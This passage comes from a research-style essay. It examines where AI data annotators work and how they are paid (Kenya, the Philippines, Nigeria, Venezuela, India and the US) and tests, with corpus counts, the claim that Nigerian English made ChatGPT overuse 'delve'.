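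Progress since then has been slow. Justice Nduma Nderi postponed rulings in both cases on 12 February 2026. On 27 April, allAfrica's *Kenya: Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* (2026) reported that the court had found for 187 former moderators over alleged violations of their labour rights. In November, Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026) reported that the Oversight Lab was calling for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that another 30 former moderators are suing Meta and Sama's Kenyan company for 3.6 billion shillings.

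Kenya's government may change the law before the courts finish with these cases. Thirty-five tech workers petitioned against a bill that they believe would protect outsourcing firms from similar claims. The workers say Kenya's president announced in December 2024 that he would change the law to shield Sama from lawsuits, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports.

Motaung's lawyers say that Sama's staff worked inside Facebook's internal systems, and that Meta's software measured their screen time and movement during working hours. If this is right, a client can hold detailed records about people it says it doesn't employ. Developers of assistants may have similar records of who ranked which answers, which could help show which annotators shaped which model. A trial is one of the few ways an outsider might see them, but nobody in the Facebook cases is asking for records about preference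 labels.

In May 2023 more than 150 moderators formed an African union, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes them as working for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI. Sama's work for OpenAI had ended more than a year earlier, but the OpenAI members may have been former Sama staff, so the description is not good evidence that OpenAI had a later contract in Kenya.

### Remotasks in the Philippines

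The Philippines gets less attention in the argument about "delve", although OpenAI's surveys found Filipinos among its early annotators. The surveys could not show what the work was like or how a vendor organised it.

Tan and Cabato (2023) interviewed 36 current and former Remotasks freelancers for the Washington Post article *Behind the AI boom, an army of workers in ‘digital sweatshops’*. They also reviewed payment records, financial statements and an internal messaging platform. Former employees told them that at least 10,000 Filipinos worked on Remotasks, and the company claimed more than 240,000 workers worldwide. The government informally estimates that over two million Filipinos do online "crowdwork" across many platforms.

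People in the Philippines were using Remotasks by 2017. In 2019 Scale AI set up a local company, Smart Ecosystem Philippines, which recruited freelancers to work in rented offices, at home or in internet cafes. In the southern city of Cagayan de Oro it used at least seven sites, including a five-storey building where about 900 people worked in shifts. Annotators working in the same building presumably had similar schooling and perhaps similar ideas about good English.

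Whether these annotators could have passed a shared preference on to a model depends on their tasks. Many labelled pedestrians and palm trees for self-driving cars, or pictures of politicians and celebrities. Others edited text so that language models like ChatGPT would not produce gibberish. An annotator's own English is more likely to reach a model through editing than through sorting abusive passages, but Tan and Cabato don't say how many people edited text or for which model. Freelancers also said that their work went through several levels of review before teams in the United States evaluated it. Those teams may have removed wording that sounded odd to Americans, or they may have checked only for accuracy.

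In the investigation, all but two of the 36 freelancers said that Remotasks had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for finished work. One woman spent four hours on a task that should have paid $2, but received only 30 cents. Supervisors often posted notices about late or missing payments on the messaging platform. Workers often earned less than the legal minimum of $6 to $10 a day, depending on the region, although they sometimes earned more.

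Competition between countries seems to have made this worse. A former employee of the local company said that rates on some Philippine projects fell from $10 a task to less than one cent around the time Remotasks expanded to India and Venezuela in 2021. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how long each task took, but workers' accounts and screenshots also pointed to a steep fall. Scale could move a project to wherever people would accept less pay. Filipino workers' influence on the language of any one dataset may therefore have depended on pay rates that month.

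Scale AI's spokesperson, Anna Franko, said that delays were "exceedingly rare", that Remotasks kept improving its pay system in response to feedback, and that specialists reviewed pay disputes. She also said the work was flexible by design. The interviews, payment records and internal notices are strong evidence that delays were not rare, at least in the places the reporters visited. The workers interviewed were not a random sample of the 10,000, so the share of all Filipino workers who lost money is unknown.

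Complaints continued in October 2025, when AFP reported that Remotasks paid around one cent for tasks that could take hours. Scale said that its hourly rates equalled or exceeded the minimum wage wherever it operated. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Scale assumes that tasks take much less time than workers say. Scale had also developed a separate service, Outlier, that advertised $30 to $50 an hour for experts in subjects such as biology or for speakers of Malay. The best-paid language work was moving towards people with particular qualifications, and a large office of general freelancers in Mindanao is less likely to shape a new assistant's style than it was in 2022.

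### The cut-off of March 2024

In March 2024 Remotasks stopped working in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan, according to Computerworld's *Scale cuts off subsidiary's remote workers in several countries* (2024), which relied on a report by the news site Rest of World. People who tried to log in saw a message that the service was unavailable in their location. Scale did not comment on the report.

Remotasks emailed its Kenyan workers that it was "discontinuing operations in your current location effective March 8", Wanga (2024) reported in *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations*. The company gave no reason, but said it had removed them from their projects and would pay for completed work through their usual accounts. Workers were sharing the email on the evening of 12 March, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Remotasks Website Suddenly Goes Offline Sparking Fears Among Kenyans* (2024),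 so some of them may have learned of the closure four days after it took effect. By the next morning the website was blocked in Kenya. TechMoran obtained another version of the email, which had no date and made the closure "effective immediately" (*Remotasks Shuts Down Operations in Kenya, Leaving Gig Workers Jobless*, 2024).

Thousands of young Kenyans depended on the site before the closure, according to Kenyans.co.ke. Okinyi, who collected interviews with some of them, says Remotasks shut thousands of accounts across African countries and regards this as discrimination by location. The workers had little protection because they were freelancers. When Sama dismissed its staff two years later, it at least had to issue redundancy notices under Kenya's Employment Act.

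Scale has not explained the closure, which could have been due to fraud, cost or a client's demands, among other possible reasons. The closure also covered Pakistan, but that doesn't help identify the reason, because many of the same explanations could apply there. There is no published evidence that Scale or its clients disliked the English of Nigerian or Kenyan annotators.

The episode shows how quickly the geography of annotation can change. A vendor removed three countries from its workforce within days, and a developer buying labels from Scale could have received work from a noticeably different group in April than in February without changing its contract. Any statement about where a model's annotators live therefore needs a date as well as a vendor. In its current *Community Guidelines*, Remotasks restricts the countries where people may use the platform and promises "every effort"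 to give notice of changes within a 30-day period, which might make another closure less sudden but would not make it less likely.

Researchers have compared Meta's Llama models from before and after this date, but it is only a rough marker. Developers can keep training with labels they bought earlier, so Nigerian judgments from 2023 could affect a model released in 2025. Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan also lost access at the same time, so a change in a model's vocabulary after March 2024 would not show which country's English had been responsible.

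### What is known about Nigerian annotators

The regional-English hypothesis, in the form that people usually give it for "delve", needs Nigerians to have made preference labels or demonstrations for an assistant, and to have made a good many of them. Nobody appears to have published a contract, payslip or court filing that shows this. The gap is plain when Nigeria is set beside the other two countries:

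| Country and work | What annotators produced | Strongest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya: Sama for OpenAI, 2021–2022 | Safety labels | Contracts and payslips that a reporter saw; confirmation from both companies |
| Kenya: Sama for Meta, 2019–2023 | Decisions on Facebook posts | Court filings and rulings |
| Kenya: Remotasks, until March 2024 | Copywriting, media labels, "AI model training" | Company emails and press reports |
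| Philippines: OpenAI's early models | Preference labels and demonstrations | OpenAI's surveys of its annotators |
| Philippines: Remotasks, from 2017 | Image and video labels, edited text | Payment records, internal messages and 36 interviews |
| Nigeria: Remotasks, until March 2024 | Not established | Reports that the platform cut off access |

The case for Nigerian influence rests on three separate facts. Nigerians could use Remotasks until March 2024, Scale AI owned Remotasks, and Scale supplied annotators to OpenAI. Each fact has decent support, but together they don't show that Nigerians on Remotasks worked on OpenAI's projects. Scale could have sent those projects to Manila and had people in Lagos label street scenes. If anything, Computerworld's description of Remotasks points that way, because its example of the work is data from lidar, the laser sensors that some self-driving cars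 use.

There is also no estimate of the number of workers in Nigeria, as there is for the Philippines (10,000), so we can't tell whether Nigerians were a large share of Scale's 240,000 workers or only a few hundred of them. OpenAI's two small surveys found no Nigerians.

Nigerians do appear in the better-documented parts of the industry, but doing other work. Kauna Malgwi, who lives in Nigeria, moderated Facebook posts for Sama. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, she and four other members of the African Content Moderators Union asked their employers for the personal data the companies held on them, in a project with the Swiss non-profit Personaldata.io. The project was meant to reveal how the outsourcing networks fitted together. *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce*, by Wangari and Vaidyanathan, reports that it produced a map of outsourced workers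 in 39 African countries, but that some firms did not answer the requests properly. Such a map can show that a firm employs people in Nigeria, but not whether they were judging a chatbot's prose.

The thin record is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. The industry's usual secrecy would have hidden any Nigerian preference labelling, and reporters went to Nairobi partly because Sama had offices there. Freelancers working from home in Nigeria would have left fewer traces. But the claim that Nigerian annotators taught ChatGPT to write "delve" is still a guess about who did the work, and a further guess about how it affected the model.

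More recently, Okeke (2026) writes in *Nigeria’s AI Training Workers Are Being Locked Out* that the most valuable AI-training platforms systematically shut Nigerians out and that only a few openings remain. If so, annotators working openly from Nigeria are unlikely to have contributed much to the assistants of 2026, even if they contributed to earlier ones.

Some workers may have contributed under another country's name. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in which the owners of American or European accounts hire people elsewhere, usually in poorer countries, to do the tasks, and the two sides split the pay. Its reporters found a WhatsApp group called "Remotask Accounts", which showed no sign of an official connection to the company. The size of this trade is unknown, but a Nigerian locked out in March 2024 could have been ranking answers again by April through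 an account registered in Germany, and Scale's records might list that person as German.

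## Interviews and surveys with annotators in Venezuela, India and the United States

Researchers can get past some of this secrecy by asking annotators what they do. Interviews and surveys can show which tasks people in a country worked on, how much English the tasks required and whether annotators could use their own judgment. They are much worse for estimating how common each task was, because only the vendors have lists of annotators to sample from, and those lists may be wrong. Most of the detailed fieldwork also ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, at a time when much of the industry's work was labelling roads for self-driving cars.

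### Why annotation platforms went to Venezuela

Around 2017, German carmakers worried about Tesla and Uber were investing billions in self-driving cars. The software needed hours of video in which people had marked every vehicle, pedestrian and tree, and the carmakers wanted at least 99% accuracy. MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) describes how this demand grew rapidly while Venezuela was going through the worst peacetime economic collapse of any country in nearly 50 years.

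The platforms paid in dollars, so even tiny payments were worth having. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) reports that Venezuelan platform annotators earned about $20 a week on average, when the national minimum wage was, by their account, about $1 a month. *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work* (Posada) quotes Melba, a retired employee of the state oil company whose monthly pension would not buy half a dozen eggs.

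Poverty only partly explains why annotation work came to Venezuela, since many countries are poorer. Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues explain in *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that when the country was richer, the government had widened access to education, given computers to young people and taught digital skills. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, the annotator at the centre of the MIT Technology Review article, had studied oil and gas engineering and started annotating on a laptop from a government school programme. Florian Schmidt, who studies the industry, told the magazine that this kind of boom needs "a mixture of poverty and good infrastructure", and that another country would probably take Venezuela's place as crises arose elsewhere.

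By mid-2018 an estimated 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with Hive Micro and Spare5, and they made up about 75% of each platform's workforce. Rest of World's *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them* applies the 75% figure to Scale AI too, probably by mistake, since MIT Technology Review dates Scale's move into Venezuela to 2019. This matters here because Scale recruited annotators for InstructGPT, and OpenAI did not name Hive Micro or Spare5 as a source of annotators.

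Scale wanted workers in Venezuela for its most labour-intensive work, labelling lidar scans of roads. In early 2020 it invited Venezuelans to join Remotasks Plus, promising training, bonuses and a minimum hourly wage. Posada, Quijano and Tubaro, in *How do platforms pay data workers?*, describe the scheme as an "experiment" that ran until April 2021, on a platform whose work included image tagging and sound transcription. Matt Park of Scale told MIT Technology Review that Venezuelans on Remotasks earned a little over 90 cents an hour on average. The magazine's reporter in Venezuela, Andrea Paola Hernández, made 11 cents in two hours, though that time included a tutorial, and beginners work slowly.

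### What Venezuelan annotators worked on

Miceli and Posada's fieldwork gives the most detail on tasks. Between July 2020 and June 2021, they signed up to three platforms operating in Venezuela, which they call Tasksource, Workerhub and Clickrating, did tasks on them and interviewed 31 of their workers. They recruited these workers by posting in annotators' Facebook and Discord groups and asking participants to suggest others. They also interviewed ten annotators at "Alamo", an outsourcing firm in Buenos Aires, along with six managers of annotation companies and eight people who buy annotation. They collected 210 sets of task instructions.

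The main tasks differed by platform:

| Platform | Main tasks | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Tasksource | Classifying images and outlining objects in them | Self-driving cars, connected devices |
| Workerhub | Classifying images, text and video; outlining objects; transcribing text | Content moderation, online shopping |
| Clickrating | Data entry; judging a search engine's output | Online search |

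Labelling images can't affect an assistant's English, so Tasksource and much of Workerhub are irrelevant to the regional-English hypothesis. Nobody has published the share of Venezuelan working hours spent on images, but Scale's lidar plans, the carmakers' money and the mix of tasks on these platforms suggest that it was large, perhaps more than half.

Most of the text work was classification. On Workerhub, annotators produced safety labels by judging whether a social media post was racist or whether a username hinted at child exploitation. On Clickrating, they saw two lists of search suggestions and chose the better one. Preference labels for an AI assistant take the same form, but search suggestions have almost no prose style.

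Miceli and Posada found just one task that resembled an AI assistant's work. A large social media company asked annotators on Clickrating to chat with users and answer their questions from a set of supplied facts. If the facts didn't answer a question, the annotators had to apologise in a set phrase and offer a related fact. Conversations like these could train a model to imitate the annotators' sentences, but so much of the wording was fixed in advance that the model would have learned little of their own English.

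Most of the annotators in the study said their English was limited. Tasksource and Clickrating gave instructions only in English, and Workerhub's automatic translations contained errors, so people relied on Google Translate and on Spanish guides written by other annotators. Someone who reads a task through Google Translate is unlikely to have a preference between "delve into" and "look at". Venezuela is therefore an unlikely source of an assistant's English vocabulary, even though it had one of the largest annotation workforces of the period. Scale had gone first to Kenya and the Philippines, partly for their excellent English, according to MIT Technology Review. It would have made sense for Scale to send English prose there and road scans to Venezuela, but no published record confirms this.

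### How far the Venezuelan samples can be trusted

For a larger study, *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) posted a Spanish questionnaire of more than 100 questions as a paid task on the platform Microworkers in December 2020 and January 2021. They ran it again on Clickworker in spring 2022. They got 214 responses from Venezuela and interviewed 22 Venezuelans.

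Of these respondents, 63% had a university degree, often in engineering or computing. Three quarters said annotation and similar online tasks were their main source of income, compared with about a third of respondents in Argentina and Brazil. These respondents earned about $70 a month on average. This is close to the $20 a week that Miceli and Posada report, and the agreement makes both figures more credible because the two teams recruited very differently.

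Neither sample can show what proportion of Venezuelan annotators did a given kind of work. The questionnaire ran on Microworkers, a general marketplace where tasks range from AI training to "liking" posts for money, so it would miss anyone who worked only on a closed platform such as Tasksource. Tubaro and colleagues accept that statistical representativeness "hardly" applies when nobody knows how many people use the platforms or who they are. Recruiting from Facebook groups finds sociable, well-connected annotators, and so probably exaggerates how much annotators help one another. But the questionnaire, which did not depend on such groups, found that Venezuelans were more likely than any other nationality to join them, so recruitment is unlikely to be the only reason they appeared to help one another.

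The four publications also overlap and probably amount to about two bodies of evidence. Casilli and colleagues report 283 questionnaires and 19 interviews from Venezuela, but much of their team also worked on another of the studies, which used the same two platforms in the same years, so many of the respondents are probably the same people. Posada interviewed 38 annotators between February and August 2021, recruiting them from eleven online groups for the three platforms he also studied with Miceli.

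Posada also found families who shared an account and individuals who had several, and concluded that even the platforms may not know how many people work for them. Some of Tubaro and colleagues' respondents used virtual private networks, which disguise a computer's location, to pose as residents of neighbouring countries and get better-paid tasks. Using these networks, like renting accounts, can make a vendor's location records wrong.

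### Working to the client's categories

Interviews are most useful for showing whose judgment a label records. Tasksource put new annotators through unpaid, week-long online courses that it called boot camps. Cecilia, one of its annotators, said trainers told them "to think like a machine and not like a human". The trainers gave the example of an annotator who labels a police car as an ordinary car. If a self-driving car later crashed into a police car, they said, the mistake would be the annotator's.

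Clients built their own assumptions into the categories. One task asked annotators to sort faces into White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian and Ambiguous, a list that made little sense to many of the Latin American annotators. In another task, "foreign language" meant any language except English. Gonzalo, who labelled hateful posts on Workerhub, said the client would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful and would mark him wrong if he did.

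The platforms enforced these categories automatically. Miceli and Posada describe three checks:

- The platform shows an annotator the same item again later and looks for a different answer.
- It mixes in items that already have a label and counts any mismatch as an error.
- It compares annotators with one another and treats the commonest answer as correct.

Annotators who scored badly could lose the task, the account and any money they had not yet withdrawn. People who relied on the platform to pay for insulin or groceries therefore had a strong reason not to argue. Managers at Alamo also discouraged disagreement, by holding meetings where a team agreed on how to interpret the client's instructions before starting. Dean, an engineer at a German firm that buys annotation, defined noise as "what doesn't fit your guidelines."

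For one project at Alamo, the client wanted the vehicles in a road video labelled and, unusually, let the annotators make up the list of names. It insisted on "neutral" Spanish, without Argentine idioms, and the team spent a lot of time arguing about which words the client would accept. If clients for English text made similar demands, annotators would have tried to keep their own variety of English out of their work, but they could only do this for words they recognised as regional. An Argentine may know that a word for "bus" sounds Argentine, while a Nigerian who thinks of "delve" as ordinary formal English would have no reason to avoid it.

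This is fairly good evidence that safety labels from Venezuela recorded the client's values more than the annotators'. It is weaker evidence about preference labels. A client can prepare correct answers for police cars and even for its own definition of hate speech, but preparing one for a choice between two competent paragraphs is much harder. The platform could still compare annotators' answers with each other, which could strengthen a regional habit. If nearly everyone on a project comes from one country, the most common answer will reflect what people there tend to like, and the platform would penalise whoever disagreed.

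Miceli and Posada did not test this or compare annotators' labels with the client's own. Their interviews show that annotators felt strong pressure to conform, but not how often their labels still differed from what the client wanted. Gonzalo's account suggests that they could differ, since the posts he judged were rarely as simple as the examples in the instructions, and he often had to work out the context himself.

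### Venezuelan annotators since 2022

Work for Venezuelans appears to have become scarcer. Their share of visits to Remotasks was already falling by 2022 as Scale recruited elsewhere. In April 2025 Rest of World reported that generative AI had made their online jobs scarce and badly paid. The jobs it described included annotation, moderating violent content and writing search-optimized articles, which a chatbot can now write for almost nothing.

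*Where does AI come from?* (2025) places Venezuelans in the lowest-paid part of the market and adds that their low rates do not always attract clients. In October 2025 AFP interviewed Fuentes, who had moved to Colombia and was working for five platforms at between 5 and 25 US cents a task. MIT Technology Review had featured her three years earlier, when she relied on a single platform, Appen, and had once averaged $70 a week. Her story fits the general decline, but because journalists have repeatedly relied on the same articulate annotator, there is less recent evidence than the number of articles suggests.

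None of the Venezuelan surveys covers 2026, and the recent reporting doesn't identify anyone who ranks answers for a current assistant. Venezuelans with good English or a profession may well do this work under other job categories, especially if they have emigrated.

### India's annotation companies

Annotators in India are often company employees on a fixed salary, whereas Venezuelans work from home for a platform. For *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan interviewed 25 annotators in India between December 2020 and July 2021, as well as ten people who manage annotation in various countries and twelve who use the results, mainly engineers and researchers. All three interviewers worked at Google, which buys annotation, but their conclusions reflect poorly on the buyers.

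Every annotator had at least a bachelor's degree, nearly always in engineering or technology. A recruitment agency had found the annotators, so the researchers checked whether it had looked only for graduates, and concluded that the annotators' companies require a degree. One manager explained that a degree is a quick way to screen for computer skills and the ability to read and write English. The companies also routinely tested applicants' programming, although none of the annotators had ever needed to program on the job.

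Annotators like these could influence a model's English more easily than the Venezuelans who depended on Google Translate, but most of them drew boxes around pedestrians and traffic signs for the car industry. The researchers had wanted a wider range of work but ran short of time and access. Ten of the twelve users of annotated data worked with text, so there was clearly demand for text annotation, though few of the annotators in the sample did that work. Holding the interviews in English would also have discouraged people who spoke it less confidently, so the study doesn't show how well Indian annotators in general know English.

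The interviews are more informative about authority. Team leaders usually based daily targets on the speed of past work, and companies raised the targets once most people could keep up. Each label then went through up to three rounds of checking, after which about 98% met the client's standard. One annotator said a client rejected a batch of images because his team had not separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction the instructions did not mention. He pointed out that the grass was behind a fence, where a self-driving car would never go, but his superiors attributed his objection to laziness.

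Wang and colleagues conclude that the interests and values of people higher up dictate what annotators do, and note that fieldwork at annotation companies in Argentina and Bulgaria had found the same. That earlier study, *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), also examined image annotation, and its Argentine company recruited mainly from very poor neighbourhoods around Buenos Aires. Deference to the client therefore appears among salaried engineering graduates, young people from slums and Venezuelans working at home, so it is hard to explain by any one country's culture or level of schooling.

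The managers said annotators typically stay for 12 to 18 months, although one manager's in-house annotators in the United States had stayed for more than three years. A developer that used the same Indian company for two successive models could easily have had almost completely different annotators for each. One of the ten managers ran operations at an annotation company in Nigeria, so the country had at least one such company by 2021. Wang and colleagues do not say what it labelled, so this adds little evidence that Nigerians ranked answers for an assistant.

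A later ethnography, *Making Data Work Count* (2023), describes work somewhat closer to the kind done for AI assistants. It covers two annotation centres affiliated with "Data Futures", a company headquartered in Bangalore that wins contracts and passes them to six centres in smaller cities and towns. Some projects employed hundreds of annotators, who together made more than 50,000 annotations a day. Workers labelled training data, checked the output of finished models and completed tasks the software could not do.

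Checking a model's output can mean judging its prose or confirming that a program has read a receipt correctly, and data from two centres can't show which is more common across India. The arrangement adds another layer between developer and annotator, since a client that signs a contract in Bangalore may get its labels from people in a town it doesn't know. People there may use English differently from the engineers Wang and colleagues interviewed, so "Indian annotators" is as broad a category as "Kenyan annotators".

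### General annotators in the United States

Americans do some of the same low-paid work. For the 2025 report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union, which is part of the Communications Workers of America, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 US annotators and interviewed 15 in depth. Survey respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and had a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance such as food aid or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and 23% had health insurance through their employer.

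Unpaid waiting lowers the effective hourly wage. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waits three unpaid hours a week makes about $13.60 an hour when the waiting is counted. For someone who waits eight hours, the figure is less than $12, and 26% of respondents waited longer than that.

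Some findings bear on label quality. In the survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they had not been properly trained for, and more than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task thought it was often too short. An annotator who has to compare two long answers in a few minutes may well judge them by length, layout and fluency, because checking the facts takes longer. That would favour polished, formal prose wherever the annotator lived. The survey did not examine this, so it is only a reasonable guess.

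A union that campaigns on low pay is more likely to hear from people who are unhappy with theirs, and there is no complete list of US annotators to compare the 160 responses with. The survey is good evidence that some US annotators are badly paid, but it doesn't show how typical $15 an hour is or how many US annotators rank an assistant's answers.

The report includes Google contract workers such as Kirn Gill II, a search quality rater, who described annotators as "little more than employee ID numbers". Search quality raters judge how well a search engine has answered a query. Miceli and Posada found Venezuelans doing very similar work through Clickrating for a large technology company they do not name, including comparing its search results with a competitor's. An American earning $15 an hour or a Venezuelan earning $20 a week could therefore be making the same kind of judgment.

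Search rating is weak evidence about the language of Google's assistant, Gemini, because raters mostly judge the relevance of pages that other people wrote. The same contractors may also have ranked Gemini's answers, which would be far more informative, but Google has not disclosed who ranked them or where those people lived. A rater's job title is not enough to tell whether they did this work, because vendors move people between projects.

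### The move to specialists

By late 2026, much of the attention and money had shifted to annotators with professional backgrounds. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes firms such as Mercor, Surge AI, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 that recruit programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to train models for companies including OpenAI and Meta. Pay reaches $150 an hour and is sometimes higher. A rate of $150 is ten times the median hourly pay in the US survey and more than 160 times what Scale said Venezuelans were earning in 2022.

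Part of the reason is that models have improved. Almost anyone could tell that InstructGPT's answer about the moon landing was better than GPT-3's list of questions. But a general annotator can't reliably choose between two well-written answers that differ on a point of contract law, so a developer has to pay a lawyer to get a useful label.

The top rate is a poor guide to what people earn. Mindrift, another firm that recruits experts, pays for each task it accepts and does not guarantee work. Investigators for the Pulitzer Center, who tracked its job advertisements from March to July 2025, heard from people who had joined and then waited weeks or months for work. Bianet found that highly qualified annotators were easily replaced. It lists underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees and people who had lost corporate jobs among those doing the work.

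Because of this waiting, a count of registered experts is also a poor guide to who produces the labels, and worldwide totals are no better. Shaikh (2026), in *Exploited Data Workers Are "the Secret Ingredient of AI Itself"*, gives the sociologist Antonio Casilli's estimate that over 160 million people are involved in data work. Casilli's 2024 chapter cites 163 million for data work and online freelancing combined, which includes designers, programmers and management consultants. If the newer estimate is based on that figure, it greatly overstates the number of annotators.

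### Which tasks moved, and when

Specialists have clearly taken on the work of writing and judging answers that need professional knowledge, in fields such as law, finance, medicine and programming. Work that most literate people can do, such as outlining objects in images, watching video, transcribing speech and sorting text into categories of harm, has tended to stay where wages are low. This division fits recent reports of annotators in Kenya and Colombia labelling video from smart glasses or doing tasks for a few cents each.

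The division between general and expert work only partly follows the one between rich and poor countries. Americans still do general annotation for $15 an hour, and a specialist can live anywhere. Outlier advertises for speakers of Malay, which suggests that knowing some languages counts as a specialism. But Tubaro and colleagues report that companies reserve some of the best-paid tasks for particular languages and countries of residence, most often in North America. If that pattern holds for expert work, Americans may have more influence on the assistants of 2026 than they had on InstructGPT, where only three of the 18 annotators who gave a nationality were American.

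Annotators' profession may also matter more than their country, as university education may have for the InstructGPT team. Lawyers in Lagos, Mumbai and Chicago have spent years reading formal documents, and they may agree with one another about good prose more than they agree with taxi drivers in their own cities. A model trained on their preferences could become more formal without picking up distinctively Nigerian, Indian or American features.

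For these reasons, the question of who trained a model has no general answer, even for one company's models. About 40 general annotators trained InstructGPT. A model from 2023 could have used labels from Remotasks while Kenyans and Nigerians still had access to it, and one from late 2026 probably depends more on professionals and on feedback from other models. A new assistant's training data may also combine a lawyer's rankings from last summer with those a student in Nairobi made three years earlier.

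## Comparing word use in national varieties of English: the case of "delve"

Contracts and interviews have not settled whether annotators' English influenced any assistant's English, so some researchers have looked for signs of it in the words that assistants use. If ChatGPT learned a word from annotators in Nigeria, Nigerians should have been using that word more than other people before ChatGPT existed, and researchers can check this in texts from that time. Most of the debate, and much of the word counting, is about "delve".

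### How one word became evidence

"Delve" first attracted attention in medical research. On 30 March 2024 Jeremy Nguyen posted figures on X showing a steep rise in its use on PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. That July, the linguist Mark Liberman reported in Language Log's *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?* that PubMed listed 629 papers using some form of the verb in 2022 and 5,526 in only part of 2024. As a share of all papers listed, this is a 17-fold increase, from 35 per 100,000 to 591.

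On 7 April Paul Graham, an investor and essayist who co-founded the start-up funder Y Combinator, wrote on X that he had noticed the word "delve" in a cold email proposing a project. He said he disliked the word but was pointing it out as a sign of ChatGPT. Ugwuanyi (2026) reports in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* that the post had over 17 million views. The day after Graham's post, OpenAI acknowledged on X that its models overuse certain words.

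Many of the angriest replies came from Nigerians, some of which TheCable (2024) collected. One person called "delve" "normal regular parlance in Nigeria and many places". Another listed "perambulate", "gallivant" and "lackadaisical" among the words that secondary school pupils used to hear every week. The writer Elnathan John recalled teachers flogging pupils for speaking their own languages, and said people in the West still made Nigerians prove what they knew. Inside Success Nigeria (2024) quotes someone who had used "delve" in stories at primary school.

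The dispute was partly about how formal writing should be. One critic told Graham that Nigerians say "delve" in everyday speech, especially when addressing a formal gathering. Pulse Nigeria's *Nigerians blast American influencer for claiming ‘delve’ is only used by ChatGPT* reports that Graham answered that this was the problem, because formal language in emails and essays usually gets in the way.

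Another reply said the difference arises because people who grow up where English is not the spoken language learn it from writing, and so use a lot of "written-first" words. The Flaming Hydra essay *Delving Into Reader's Digest* makes a similar conjecture about Nigerian English and print culture. If these conjectures are right, Nigerian writers and language models could share a vocabulary because both learned from formal prose, which is the shared-source explanation.

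On 16 April, Alex Hern wrote in a Guardian column that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in the English of England or the US. He said the workers training the models had provided examples in that English, resulting in "an AI system that writes slightly like an African". Willison (2024), in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, called this "a pretty solid theory". Also on 16 April, Rohit Aggarwal, a professor at the University of Utah, told LinkedIn readers who often saw "delve" that they now knew where it came from. Neither Willison nor Aggarwal gave a count of the word in Nigerian texts.

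The theory also changed slightly as it spread. Hern described annotators writing examples for the model (demonstrations), while Willison described them voting on the best answers (preference labels). A passage that the blogger ayjay quotes leaves out annotators. In that version, models train on nearly the whole internet, Nigeria has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, and some Nigerian usage becomes general. These versions lead to different predictions about how often a model should use "delve".

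### What has to be true

The regional-English hypothesis holds only if all three of these claims are true. First, "delve" was more common in the annotators' English than in most of the text a model learns from. Second, those annotators wrote or judged the model's prose, rather than labeling abusive content or outlining cars in images. Third, their work made the model use the word more.

No published record shows Nigerians making preference labels for OpenAI, so the claim that they did this work is still a guess. Testing whether such labels made ChatGPT use "delve" more often requires experiments. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) describes one in which participants in India showed no overall preference for overused words. The claim about annotators' English is the easiest to check, because that only requires counting words in texts written before ChatGPT.

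### Counts from small collections

Juzek and Ward first compared PubMed abstracts from 2020 and 2024 to find 50 words that had become more common for no obvious reason, which ruled out words such as "omicron". They kept the 21 that ChatGPT-3.5 also used significantly more than people did. Four of the five fastest-growing words were forms of "delve", and "delves" rose from 0.2 to 14 uses per million words.

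This growth probably explains much of the attention the word received, since readers are more likely to notice a word that used to be rare than one that was already common. Ugwuanyi attributes the attention to ideology, pointing out that "delve" came only ninth in one list of ChatGPT's most common words. But "explore", which came first, was already a common word, so readers were less likely to notice it.

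Juzek and Ward then searched for all 21 words in the International Corpus of English (ICE), which has matching collections of texts from many countries. They found that the words weren't especially common in any variety of English. This counts against the hypothesis, but most of the national collections contain only about a million words. With samples that small, researchers could detect a tenfold difference in use but could easily miss a twofold one. For example, if Americans used "delve" three times per million words and Nigerians six times, the Nigerian count would still be no higher than the American one about one time in five, by chance alone.

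Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, did find a difference. Chooi counted pairs of neighbouring words, such as "delve into", in the written part of ICE's Nigerian collection and in a sample of the Corpus of Contemporary American English. A collection has almost as many pairs as words, so the counts convert easily into rates. But a single use of "delve" normally falls into two pairs. In "to delve into", for example, it appears in both "to delve" and "delve into". The number of actual uses is therefore about half the number of pairs:

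| | Nigerian texts | US texts |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs containing "delve" | 5 | 22 |
| All pairs | 400,782 | 7,004,385 |
| Pairs with "delve" per million | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| Probable number of uses | about 3 | about 11 |
| Probable uses per million words | 7.5 | 1.6 |

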